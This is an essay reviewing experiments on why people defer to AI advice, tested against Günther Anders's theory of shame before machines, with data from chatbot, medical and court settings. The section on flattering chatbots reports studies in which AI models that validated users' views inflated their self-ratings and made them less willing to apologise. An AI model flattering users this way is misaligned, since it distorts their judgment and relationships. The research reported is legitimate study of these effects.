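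Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published *Algorithm Appreciation*, which seemed to show the opposite. They measured how far people moved towards advice. If a woman guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 70 kilograms, is then told 80 kilograms and changes her guess to 74, she has moved 40% of the way. In their first experiment, 202 people made estimates of this kind and all received the same advice. They moved about 45% of the way when they thought it came from an algorithm and about 30% when they thought it came from other people.

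This comes close to the test proposed earlier, in which only the label on the advice changes. People did defer more to the machine, as Anders's argument requires. But they also had good reason to expect an algorithm to estimate better, and they still gave slightly more weight to their own first guess than to the machine's advice. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

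The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Dietvorst's participants rejected a model mainly after watching it make mistakes, while Logg's had seen none. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes their analysis as an attempt to explain such mixed findings. They argued that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the decision doesn't have to be tailored to an individual, and that they otherwise prefer the human.

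MIT Sloan explains that coders rated every study on both points, and gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of people preferring AI. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and where either failed, they preferred humans by 0.50. These differences are modest. With a gap of 0.27, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than one of the human about 58% of the time.

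Whether people prefer human or machine advice depends on the task, as one would expect if they were roughly judging which is likely to do the job better. If people felt inferior to machines by nature, they should feel that way in most situations. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from over 119,000 people and also found that capability affects whether people accept AI.

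Qin and colleagues also report that people preferred AI more strongly when it was a physical robot than when it was an invisible algorithm, which may fit Anders's writing about gleaming exhibits. The preference was also stronger in countries with low unemployment. Perhaps people admire machines more easily when they aren't worried about losing their jobs to them, though countries differ in many other ways.

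### Advice that is almost always wrong

Deferring to a reliable machine is usually sensible, so researchers who want to isolate deference need one that gives wrong answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Few people remember such details, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up a wrong answer.

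The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions and could decline any of them. Some participants could also consult an AI model. In the first experiment the model answered live, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in later experiments the researchers showed participants wrong answers it had given earlier. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically.

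In the last three experiments, some participants also earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They neither gained nor lost anything by saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
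| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost never admitted that they didn't know an answer. They answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right. It made little difference whether people had to ask for the advice or found it already on the screen, though this compares people in different experiments.

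Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a participant was more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants without AI answered 27% of questions correctly and 32% incorrectly, so they would lose about three cents on average over six questions. Those with AI answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, and would lose about 36 cents.

When paid, people in the second experiment consulted the AI on 4.93 questions out of six instead of 5.44, and those in the third on 4.53 instead of 5.27. They also got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people more willing to say "I don't know", but less so when AI was available. They didn't find that difference in any of the three experiments. In the third, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it.

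Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants couldn't know that the tool was unreliable. Many had probably used chatbots that answered questions about films correctly. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these models were often right on all but the hardest. A participant who expected the AI to know the colour of the turtle was wrong about this particular model, but her mistake was reasonable and had nothing to do with what she thought of herself.

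Trust doesn't fully explain the results either. Someone who fully trusted the AI should have consulted it at least as often when money was at stake, but people consulted it less. They seem to have had some doubts about it that they didn't bother to act on when nothing depended on the answer. This is consistent with people trying to save effort, since copying an answer takes less work than searching one's memory or deciding that one doesn't know.

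Felt inferiority fits these results better than it fits the simulator results. It predicts that people will keep deferring even when it costs them money, and most of them did. Even among paid participants in the third experiment, those with AI said "I don't know" to only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it. But ten cents is a small sum, and people who mistakenly trusted the AI would also keep using it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have told some participants truthfully how often the model was wrong. Anyone who deferred only out of trust should then have stopped.

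### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the reasoning. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave regard AI as a third mode of human thinking, beside intuition and deliberation. Their experiments are interesting whether or not one accepts that theory.

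In one experiment, participants received seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. A puzzle of this type might be to find the price of a saucer when a cup and saucer together cost £11 and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer. Most people first think the saucer costs £1, but it costs 50p. Participants could consult an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

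In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. The 121 who had no AI solved 46% of them. The others consulted the AI about half the time. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They solved 71% of the puzzles on which the AI was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those on which it was set to answer wrongly.

The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred, because many would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway. Someone who already thinks the saucer costs £1 isn't deferring when the AI agrees. The fall from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure, though it understates the effect on those who consulted the AI because it also includes people who didn't.

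Access to the AI did not lower people's average score either. The AI was right on half the puzzles, so the two figures for people with AI average about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. By the rule given earlier, someone who solves 46% of such puzzles does no worse by siding with a machine that solves 50%. She could do better by checking its reasoning, but most people evidently didn't check it. Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that surrender does not mean using AI is irrational. He also called the experiments a "clean demonstration" and not a full account of how people use AI.

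In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants consulted the AI on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without the time limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% and 75%). This counts a little against the idea that people defer to save effort, since one might then expect them to defer more when hurried. But typing a question and reading the reply also takes time, so using the AI didn't save much.

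The third experiment is more relevant to Anders. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI, they overruled 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92% of the time versus 88%.

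So these people became more discriminating, not just more suspicious, and they contradicted the machine readily enough once they had a reason to. If they had felt that someone like them had no business contradicting it, twenty cents should not have made much difference. Shaw and Nave can't say whether the money or the feedback caused the change, because they always gave both together. People still followed well over half of the wrong answers, so a good deal of deference still needs explaining.

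Shaw and Nave also looked at who deferred. In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the usual odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored one standard deviation above average on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the usual odds. The result for trust doesn't show whether people deferred out of shame, since the visitor Anders described would presumably also say he trusted machines. Because intelligence was also related to deference, researchers studying self-doubt need to compare people of equal skill.

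### People who rate themselves as experts

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to making that comparison. It examines how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of 455, excluding those who failed checks such as a test of whether they understood the instructions.

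Participants each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. In each decision, two options were good and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option and said how confident they were, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group got advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random, and the researchers had told them that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help.

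The researchers then counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice. The AI never recommended a bad option. If a participant had already chosen one of the good options, it recommended the other. Switching in that case gained the participant nothing, so it was close to pure deference.

Participants first rated their own financial skill. Wolczynski and colleagues called the top 30% "experts", whether or not they had any qualifications. When the AI advised on everything, these self-rated experts accepted its recommendation 38% of the time and everyone else 73% of the time. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers accounted for participants' confidence and whether they had already picked a good option.

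People with a lower opinion of their own ability deferred much more, even when they had made an equally good choice. This is the best evidence in these experiments for something like felt inferiority. But the participants were judging their skill with money, which is very different from judging their own worth. A nurse may know that she is bad at pensions and not mind. Also, one equally good choice doesn't show that two people are equally skilled, since one of them may have guessed.

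With the AI that sometimes gave no advice, self-rated experts accepted the recommendation 53% of the time instead of 38%. Everyone else accepted it 68% of the time instead of 73%, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' change to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's views against their own. The experts found this tiring and reported less mental strain when the AI advised less often.

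An AI that sometimes gives no advice might seem less superior, and so make people feel less inferior. If feeling inferior drove deference, the people with the least confidence in their own skill should have deferred clearly less to such an AI. They may have deferred slightly less. But the instructions presented the missing advice as part of a deliberate design and gave people no reason to think that the AI had reached its limits.

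### Confidence and a hidden feeling

People who used AI in these experiments were generally more confident than people who didn't, which seems hard to reconcile with shame. In the second experiment on films, unpaid participants rated their confidence in their answers at 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the figures were 77 and 65, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers from the AI.

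But confidence in an answer is different from confidence in oneself. A participant who copies the machine's answer and rates their confidence in it at 76 may mean only that the machine is probably right. Someone who felt worthless beside the machine could give the same rating, or a higher one. These ratings are evidence against general self-doubt only if people regard the answer as their own. Marcoccia and colleagues think they may well, because earlier research found that people who search the internet come to overrate their own knowledge.

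A defender of Anders could also reply that the worker in his factory example feels nothing while he keeps up with the belt, and feels ashamed when he falls out of step. Participants who simply follow the AI are like the worker keeping up, so the theory would predict their confidence. This is a fair reading of the essay, but it means dropping the claim that people defer *because* they are ashamed. They would feel ashamed only when they stopped deferring and failed, and fear of that shame would have to keep them deferring the rest of the time.

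If fear of failing makes people defer to AI, they should have deferred more when Shaw and Nave started telling them immediately whether they were wrong, since every failed attempt to overrule the AI would now hurt. Instead, they became more willing to overrule it when it was wrong. The experiment doesn't refute this version of the theory, because money may have outweighed the fear.

All these people could have a hidden feeling that has no effect on their deference. The feeling is a cause only if it changes somebody's behaviour, and researchers can then detect its effect by measuring the feeling and the deference together.

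None of these experiments asked participants whether they felt ashamed, or compared their sense of their own worth with how often they deferred. Skitka asked about nervousness and responsibility, Dietvorst and colleagues about confidence in the forecasts, and Shaw and Nave about trust in AI and the enjoyment of thinking. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in answers, and Wolczynski and colleagues measured perceived skill and mental strain.

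Testing for this shame would not be hard. Psychologists have short questionnaires for both shame and self-esteem, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment already includes a good moment to use one, when a participant overrules the AI and learns a second later that it was right. The researchers could ask participants how they feel about themselves at that point, then see whether they follow the AI's advice on the next puzzle. They could do the same with participants who wrongly overrule advice labelled as coming from a human expert. If participants felt worse after wrongly overruling the AI than after wrongly overruling the expert, and deferred more to the AI because of it, this would be the first experimental support for Anders's idea.

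## Experiments on how people judge themselves beside machines

Other experimenters have measured what people think of themselves when a machine replaces them, beats them or criticises them. Several of the experiments include a comparison group who face a person instead. If Anders was right, losing to a machine should hurt at least as much as losing to a person.

### Replaced, beaten and helped

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people how they felt about workers losing their jobs to robots and software or to other people. People tended to prefer human replacements when someone else's job was lost, but robots when they imagined losing their own. The researchers attribute this to self-threat, a drop in a person's sense of their own worth, which was smaller when a machine took the job. However, being replaced by a machine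 made people more worried about their economic future. The researchers also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers, and Big Think reports that a third expected technology to replace them soon but still preferred robots to human replacements.

This counts against Anders's main claim. If an agency replaces a translator with a younger colleague, the translator has to accept that someone with the same training does her job better. If the agency installs software instead, the software is a substitute for translators in general, and she can think as well of herself as before. In the Technical University of Munich's *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology*, Christoph Fuchs said that for people who have lost their job to a robot, boosting self-esteem is less of a priority than teaching them new skills.

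An older theory predicts the same result. In the 1980s the psychologist Abraham Tesser argued that being outdone hurts most when the rival is close to us and the skill matters to us. A violinist may mind that her sister plays better than she does, but not that a record player does. Anders could reply that T. no longer saw machines as a different kind of rival, and neither did Lee Sedol when he counted them among his competitors. That may be true of Lee, but most of the people Granulo and colleagues studied did not see machines that way. However, they were mostly imagining a job loss, and the studies took place before chatbots could write well.

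Also in 2019, Alap Kshirsagar and colleagues had people compete for money against a real robot arm at the dull task of counting letters. When the robot performed better, people rated themselves as less competent, liked the robot less and tried slightly less hard. This supports Anders's starting point, since a good machine lowered people's opinion of themselves. But the experiment included no human rival, who might have lowered it as much or more. People's dislike of the robot also fits his account poorly, because the deserter in his essay admires the machines he feels inferior to.

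In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants imagined getting help at work from either an AI or a person, whether they had asked for it or the helper had stepped in first. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". They felt more threatened by help they had not requested, and more threatened by the AI than by the human helper.

That is the result Anders's argument requires, and it may differ from Granulo's because unrequested help from an assistant implies that this particular person can't cope. But feeling threatened made people less willing to accept the help, so the threat reduced deference. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected something similar when their participants bet on themselves against a better model.

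### Which traits count as human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found people doing nearly the opposite of Anders's deserter, who takes the machine's side. They started with a list of 20 human attributes, including some that people think AI shares, such as using logic, and others that people think it lacks, such as having a personality. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, though only slightly on the shared ones.

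Santoro and Monin then gave about 800 people an article to read. Half read about an AI revolution and the others about the remarkable features of trees. Afterward, everyone rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes machines lack, such as morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect and report it from five studies with 5,111 participants.

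Anders's account of desertion to the machines' side predicts that people would play down personality and play up logic after reading about AI. The participants did the opposite, though a defender of Anders could call this bravado.

The result doesn't show that people felt threatened either. Someone who has just read about cats might say that barking is more essential to being a dog, without feeling threatened by cats. People may also think morality is essential to being human and still wish they were faster at sums. Writing for SPSP, an American society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin themselves ask whether people who routinely use AI still find its advances threatening.

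Other experiments found that machines can lower people's view of humanity. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who saw machines with social and emotional abilities thought the machines had something like a human mind, and then judged real people to be less human. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that participants who had seen robots dance or show emotion were more likely to support giving workers shakes instead of meals, or housing them in capsule dormitories.

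This looks like the reification Anders wrote about, except that people thought less of humans after seeing a machine that resembled humans. When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, people saw real people as *more* human. T. felt small because the exhibits were so much better than his hands, but superiority of that sort had the opposite effect in these experiments. The participants were also judging workers in general, so we can learn little from the results about how they judged themselves.

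### Blushing in front of a machine

Anders claimed that things had become the authority before whom people feel ashamed. One way to test this is to put people in an awkward situation and vary who or what is watching. In 2010 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave people a mock medical examination run by either a plain technical box or a robot, and participants were less embarrassed with the box than with the robot. Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn reported in 2023 that people buying embarrassing products, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted disease, were more willing to deal with a robot than with a human assistant because they felt the robot would not judge them.

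Gale Lucas and colleagues found the same with conversation. In 2014 they had 239 people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a computer ran the interviewer, while others believed a person operated it from another room. The first group were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and less concerned with making a good impression.

People's beliefs about machines help to explain this. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated what 26 things, including AI systems, could do and feel. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, and it is hard to feel ashamed in front of something we see that way. Bernard Williams's view that shame requires an onlooker whose opinion we respect seems to describe most people better than Anders's reply that we naturally feel things looking at us.

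One good defense of Anders is that he was writing about machines that excel at something the person does badly. The people in these experiments were hiding an illness or a private worry, and health is not something the pharmacy robot does better than they do. So the experiments count against the idea that a machine can serve as a general audience for shame, but they don't cover somebody who fails at a task while a machine watches and then does it perfectly.

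Criticism at work comes a little closer, because there the machine does evaluate a person's ability. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, ran three experiments with 772 full-time employees. In two of them, people imagined a monthly report that put them in the bottom 30% of their department. In the third, they thought up ideas for a company coffee area, and all got the same bad review whatever they wrote. The only difference was whether the criticism came from a boss or an AI system. People rated their shame and their confidence in their own ability from 1 to 5.

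| Experiment | Shame, boss | Shame, AI | Confidence, boss | Confidence, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, imagined report (293 people) | 3.59 | 3.34 | 2.61 | 2.37 |
| United States, imagined report (207) | 3.47 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| China, actual task (272) | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.46 |

The boss caused more shame than the AI all three times. Shame scores for the AI were well above the bottom of the scale, but we can't tell how much of that shame the AI produced, because everyone in the experiments was criticized. The scores were also averages of how "ashamed", "humiliated" and "disgraced" people said they felt, so someone could score high by feeling humiliated without feeling ashamed.

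However, people doubted their ability more after criticism from the AI than from the boss. Li and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to think AI systems are accurate and impartial. The result partly supports Anders's complaint that people now treat only the statements of objects as objective, since these employees took the AI's criticism more seriously than the boss's. But a man can believe his bathroom scales without feeling that they look down on him. If he has reason to think the scales are more accurate than his wife's guess, he also ought to revise his opinion of his weight more in response to their reading.

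One result of the third experiment fits Anders's view better. Before the task, Li and colleagues gave people a test about AI and then told them, falsely, that they had beaten either 90% or only 10% of other participants. Those who thought they knew little about AI felt much less shame before the machine (2.50) than before the boss (3.15). Those who thought they knew a lot felt nearly the same before both (2.82 and 2.93). So people can feel about as much shame before a machine as before a boss, at least if they have just been told they know a lot about AI. Anders might have expected the opposite, since his examples are people overawed by equipment they don't understand.

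None of these experiments gave participants a chance to defer to a machine. Li and colleagues asked about withdrawal from work, such as thoughts of staying away, and found that both shame and loss of confidence were linked to it. That fits the urge to hide, but withdrawing from work is different from taking a machine's advice.

In *Shame or Anger?*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 265 people to read about Chen Yu, an employee who had fallen short at work. Those who read that a manager had criticised Chen Yu expected the employee to feel more shame (3.57 out of 5) than those who read that an AI system had done so (2.88), and slightly less anger (2.05 compared with 2.25). Participants were judging somebody else's feelings, and their answers may differ from what they would feel themselves.

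The anger matters because an angry person usually objects to the verdict or to how somebody reached it. Liao and colleagues argue that AI criticism makes people angry because it is rigid and leaves them no chance to explain. In their survey of 659 employees at nine Chinese firms, people who felt more shame also reported more effort to improve at their jobs. The correlation was 0.86, high enough that it may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. But if shame does make employees work on their own skills, that is a reason to doubt that it makes them defer to machines.

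### A good opinion of oneself

Perhaps machines affect people's self-esteem only after they have worked with one for a while. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They solved 13 on average, while a larger group in earlier research had solved about 9.5 without AI. The people using ChatGPT thought they had solved 16.5, three or four more than they had.

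Before starting, people guessed how many problems they would solve without AI and how many ChatGPT would solve on its own, and afterwards they guessed again. Their average guess for ChatGPT rose from about 16.5 to 17.7, while their average guess for themselves stayed at 11.6. The spread of the ChatGPT guesses shows that a few people must have typed impossible numbers above 20, so those two averages are slightly unreliable.

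The participants placed themselves about six problems behind ChatGPT. The real gap was probably closer to four, since ChatGPT alone solved 13.65 problems. They therefore had the sense of inferiority that Anders's theory requires. Yet after about 40 minutes with the machine, they thought no worse of their own minds. They also guessed that they had done better than about 69% of the other participants. These results don't measure pain, and a person could keep the same estimate of themselves and feel worse about it. But Anders said that shame grows the longer it lasts, and these results show no sign of that.

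Santoro and Monin's participants said that humans were more capable than AI at everything on a list of 20 attributes, whereas Fernandes's participants said that ChatGPT was more capable than they were at logic. The comparison is limited because the two groups answered different questions. Still, it suggests that people can think a machine is more capable than they are without thinking it is more capable than humans in general, which is the belief that Anders's shame requires.

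Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment, with 452 people, suggests that AI was not responsible for the overestimation, though their paper's title may imply that it was. People with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and guessed they had scored 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overestimated by just under four problems, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate guesses. People who score badly on this test tend to rate themselves highly whether or not a computer is helping them.

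In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a final test of six questions, and on average they underestimated it. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their score by 0.93 and those with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. If using AI had made people ashamed of their own abilities, we would expect the AI users to underestimate themselves more.

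Some contented users may resemble Anders's factory worker while he keeps up with the belt. In the first experiment on logic problems, 31 people described their work with ChatGPT as something "we" did, and they guessed the highest scores, about 18 out of 20. They sound a little like people who have become part of the machine. But nobody told them how they had done, so they had no occasion to feel ashamed of failing to keep up.

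Some chatbots improve people's opinion of themselves. The preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 3,285 Americans chatted briefly with chatbots about subjects such as gun control. Some talked to a chatbot told to validate their opinions, and others talked to one that questioned those opinions. After talking to the agreeable chatbot, people were more inclined to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. The work had not yet gone through peer review in January 2026, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026).

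Flattery by a machine seems to be the reverse of Promethean shame, though it partly supports what Anders said about authority. A chatbot's agreement can only make people feel cleverer if they give that agreement some weight. Rathje's participants also considered the flattering chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. In experiments with 2,405 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a quarrel. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, telling people that the response came from an AI did not weaken the effect.

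Machines can evidently act as judges, but people seem to accept their judgments more readily when they are favourable. This makes another cause of deference plausible. A man who has quarrelled with his brother may keep consulting a chatbot because it tells him he was right, and he can enjoy hearing this without feeling inferior to it.

### Ashamed of using AI

Nicholas Carr thought that people who use AI to write are secretly ashamed of it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 people, that tested a similar idea. In the first, people expected others to see them as lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, participants did judge people who got help from AI this way.

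The penalty for using AI can cost money. The poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024) reports that in a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

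The penalty gives people good reason to keep quiet about using AI, and the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* says that it can cause employees to hide their use. Hiding is typical of shame, but people also hide things they aren't ashamed of when telling others would harm them. For example, employees who are looking for another job don't usually tell their managers.

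Even where people do feel shame, they are ashamed of looking lazy to a colleague, which isn't the shame Anders described. The reviewers held the engineer to a human standard of effort and skill, and thought less of her for relying on a machine. Reviewers who valued machines above people should have thought more of her. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research that fits this reading. People objected much less to using AI for writing code or organising schedules than for social tasks that bind people together. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, explained that using AI for these social tasks makes others think you care less. A bridegroom would face the same objection whether a chatbot or a paid ghostwriter wrote his wedding speech.

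The penalty may not last. In Reif and colleagues' hiring task, it came from people who didn't use AI themselves, and there are fewer of them every year. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as the tools become standard, knowing who uses them tells people less, and that colleagues also respond to the quality of the resulting work. If the embarrassment fades as more people use AI, that will be further evidence that it depended on the people around the user, whereas Anders would have expected it to grow as machines improved.

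### Bodies beside artificial pictures

Anders thought we had most reason to be ashamed of our bodies, and the best support for his view comes from experiments on how people see faces and bodies. In 2018 Mariska Kleemans and colleagues showed Instagram pictures to 144 girls aged 14 to 18. Some saw ordinary photographs, while others saw the same photographs with the skin smoothed and the bodies slimmed. The girls who saw the retouched versions were less satisfied with their own bodies afterwards, especially if they often compared themselves with others. They rated the retouched pictures more highly and mostly failed to notice the slimming.

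These girls may have felt bad simply because they thought they were looking at prettier girls. But telling viewers that a photograph has been altered may not help. Psychologists have tested such labels many times, and a 2020 review by Elisa Danthinne and colleagues found that they did not protect people's satisfaction with their bodies. France has required advertisers since 2017 to label photographs in which they have altered a model's figure.

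The ordinary explanation has trouble accounting for this. It implies that a girl who learns that nobody has legs like that should feel better, just as a runner who loses a race feels better on learning that the winner cheated. Anders can explain why she doesn't. He said that women who wore make-up wanted the finish of a manufactured article. If the girl wants that too, learning that the legs were manufactured gives her no reason to stop wanting them.

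There are other possible explanations. The picture may affect viewers before they read the label, or the label may draw their attention to the parts of the body that the advertiser changed. The girl may also reason, correctly, that the boys in her class have seen the same pictures and don't allow for the retouching when they judge how girls look. In that case she is still worrying about what people think of her, and a computer has only changed the standard they judge her by.

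In 2020, Marika Tiggemann and colleagues studied women aged 18 to 30 who took a photograph of themselves and edited it. Afterwards, the women were less satisfied with their faces. They were comparing themselves with an improved copy of themselves, which is closer to Anders's idea than anything in the research on chatbots. Anders thought people valued pictures partly as spare copies, but he did not foresee that a copy might make the original look defective.

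Research on body image also gives some support to Anders's claim that shame needs no audience. In 1998 Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had students try on either a swimsuit or a sweater, alone in a room with a full-length mirror. Women in swimsuits reported more shame about their bodies than women in sweaters. Fredrickson argues that women learn to look at themselves as an observer would, which would mean they had an imagined human onlooker, in Williams's sense.

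Researchers could test Anders's theory against ordinary comparison by showing two groups the same face, telling one group that it belongs to a real woman and the other that a computer generated it. Ordinary comparison predicts that the second group will feel better about their own faces than the first group. Anders's theory predicts that they will feel at least as bad as the first group, and that some will say they wish somebody had designed them too.

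If the experiment supported Anders, it would show that people can feel ashamed before something manufactured, but it would not explain why they defer to machines. A girl who feels plain beside a retouched picture may well download the same app to slim her waist in her own photos. She would be imitating a product, as he said people would, but she would have no more reason than before to rely on the app for other tasks, such as algebra.

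## Records of systems in use: medicine, courts, offices and chatbots

People who followed a machine's wrong advice in an experiment typically lost a few cents. At work, a doctor who does the same may miss a cancer, and a lawyer may have to explain the mistake to an angry judge. Records of machines in everyday use can show whether people still defer when mistakes are this serious, but hardly any of these records describe how people felt.

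### Doctors with and without the machine

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can now analyse the video during the procedure and mark anything suspicious. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied how doctors perform without this help once they are used to it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

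Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points, though with numbers this small the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. It also warns that the season or the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. The mix matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The fall remained when the researchers allowed for age and sex.

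However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such programs.

If the fall was real, the doctors had probably lost some skill or become less attentive. Someone who expects the program to mark every growth may search the picture less carefully, and keep the habit when the program is off. According to Rogelberg (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and he suspected that overreliance on AI partly explained it.

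Neither explanation shows what the doctors thought of themselves. With the program off, they had no advice to defer to. A doctor who felt inferior to the program might have been discouraged without it, but she might equally have looked harder, knowing that nothing would catch what she missed. Feeling inferior could therefore raise or lower the detection rate, so a lower rate is not evidence that the doctors felt that way. People can also lose a skill without noticing, in which case they can't be ashamed of the loss.

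To find out whether doctors defer to machines, we need to know what they do when a machine's assessment differs from theirs. Some of the best recent figures come from a study of breast screening in Germany, published by Nora Eisemann and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It followed 119 radiologists who read the X-rays of more than 460,000 women, using an AI program for over half of them. If a radiologist judged an X-ray normal but the program rated it highly suspicious, a warning prompted her to look again. This happened 3,959 times, and the radiologists accepted the warning 1,077 times (about 27%).

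The radiologists had some reason to resist the program's warnings. Even among the warnings they accepted, fewer than one in five led to a diagnosis of cancer. But those diagnoses were in 204 women, whose cancers the radiologists might otherwise have missed. Other hospitals might get different figures, because the radiologists chose when to use the program and the researchers included employees of the company that makes it.

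Shaw and Nave's volunteers deferred to a chatbot much more readily than the radiologists did to their program. The radiologists were experts and had reached a conclusion before the program's output contradicted it, and both facts probably made the output easier to reject.

Doctors have resisted older software at least as firmly. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety warnings they saw while prescribing. Karen Nanji and colleagues later had reviewers examine such overrides in American outpatient care, and the reviewers judged only about half to be appropriate. Ignoring a machine can be as thoughtless as obeying it, since a doctor who sees dozens of warnings a day may click them away unread.

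### Judges and call screeners

Many American courts give judges a computer-generated score for the risk that a defendant, if released, will miss his trial or commit another crime. Reformers expected these scores to sharply reduce the number of people jailed awaiting trial. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites one study that found no effect and another that found a much smaller fall than the reformers had hoped for. This was in large part because judges differed widely in how far they followed the scores.

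Judges who trust their own instincts over a risk score may be acting on prejudice. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

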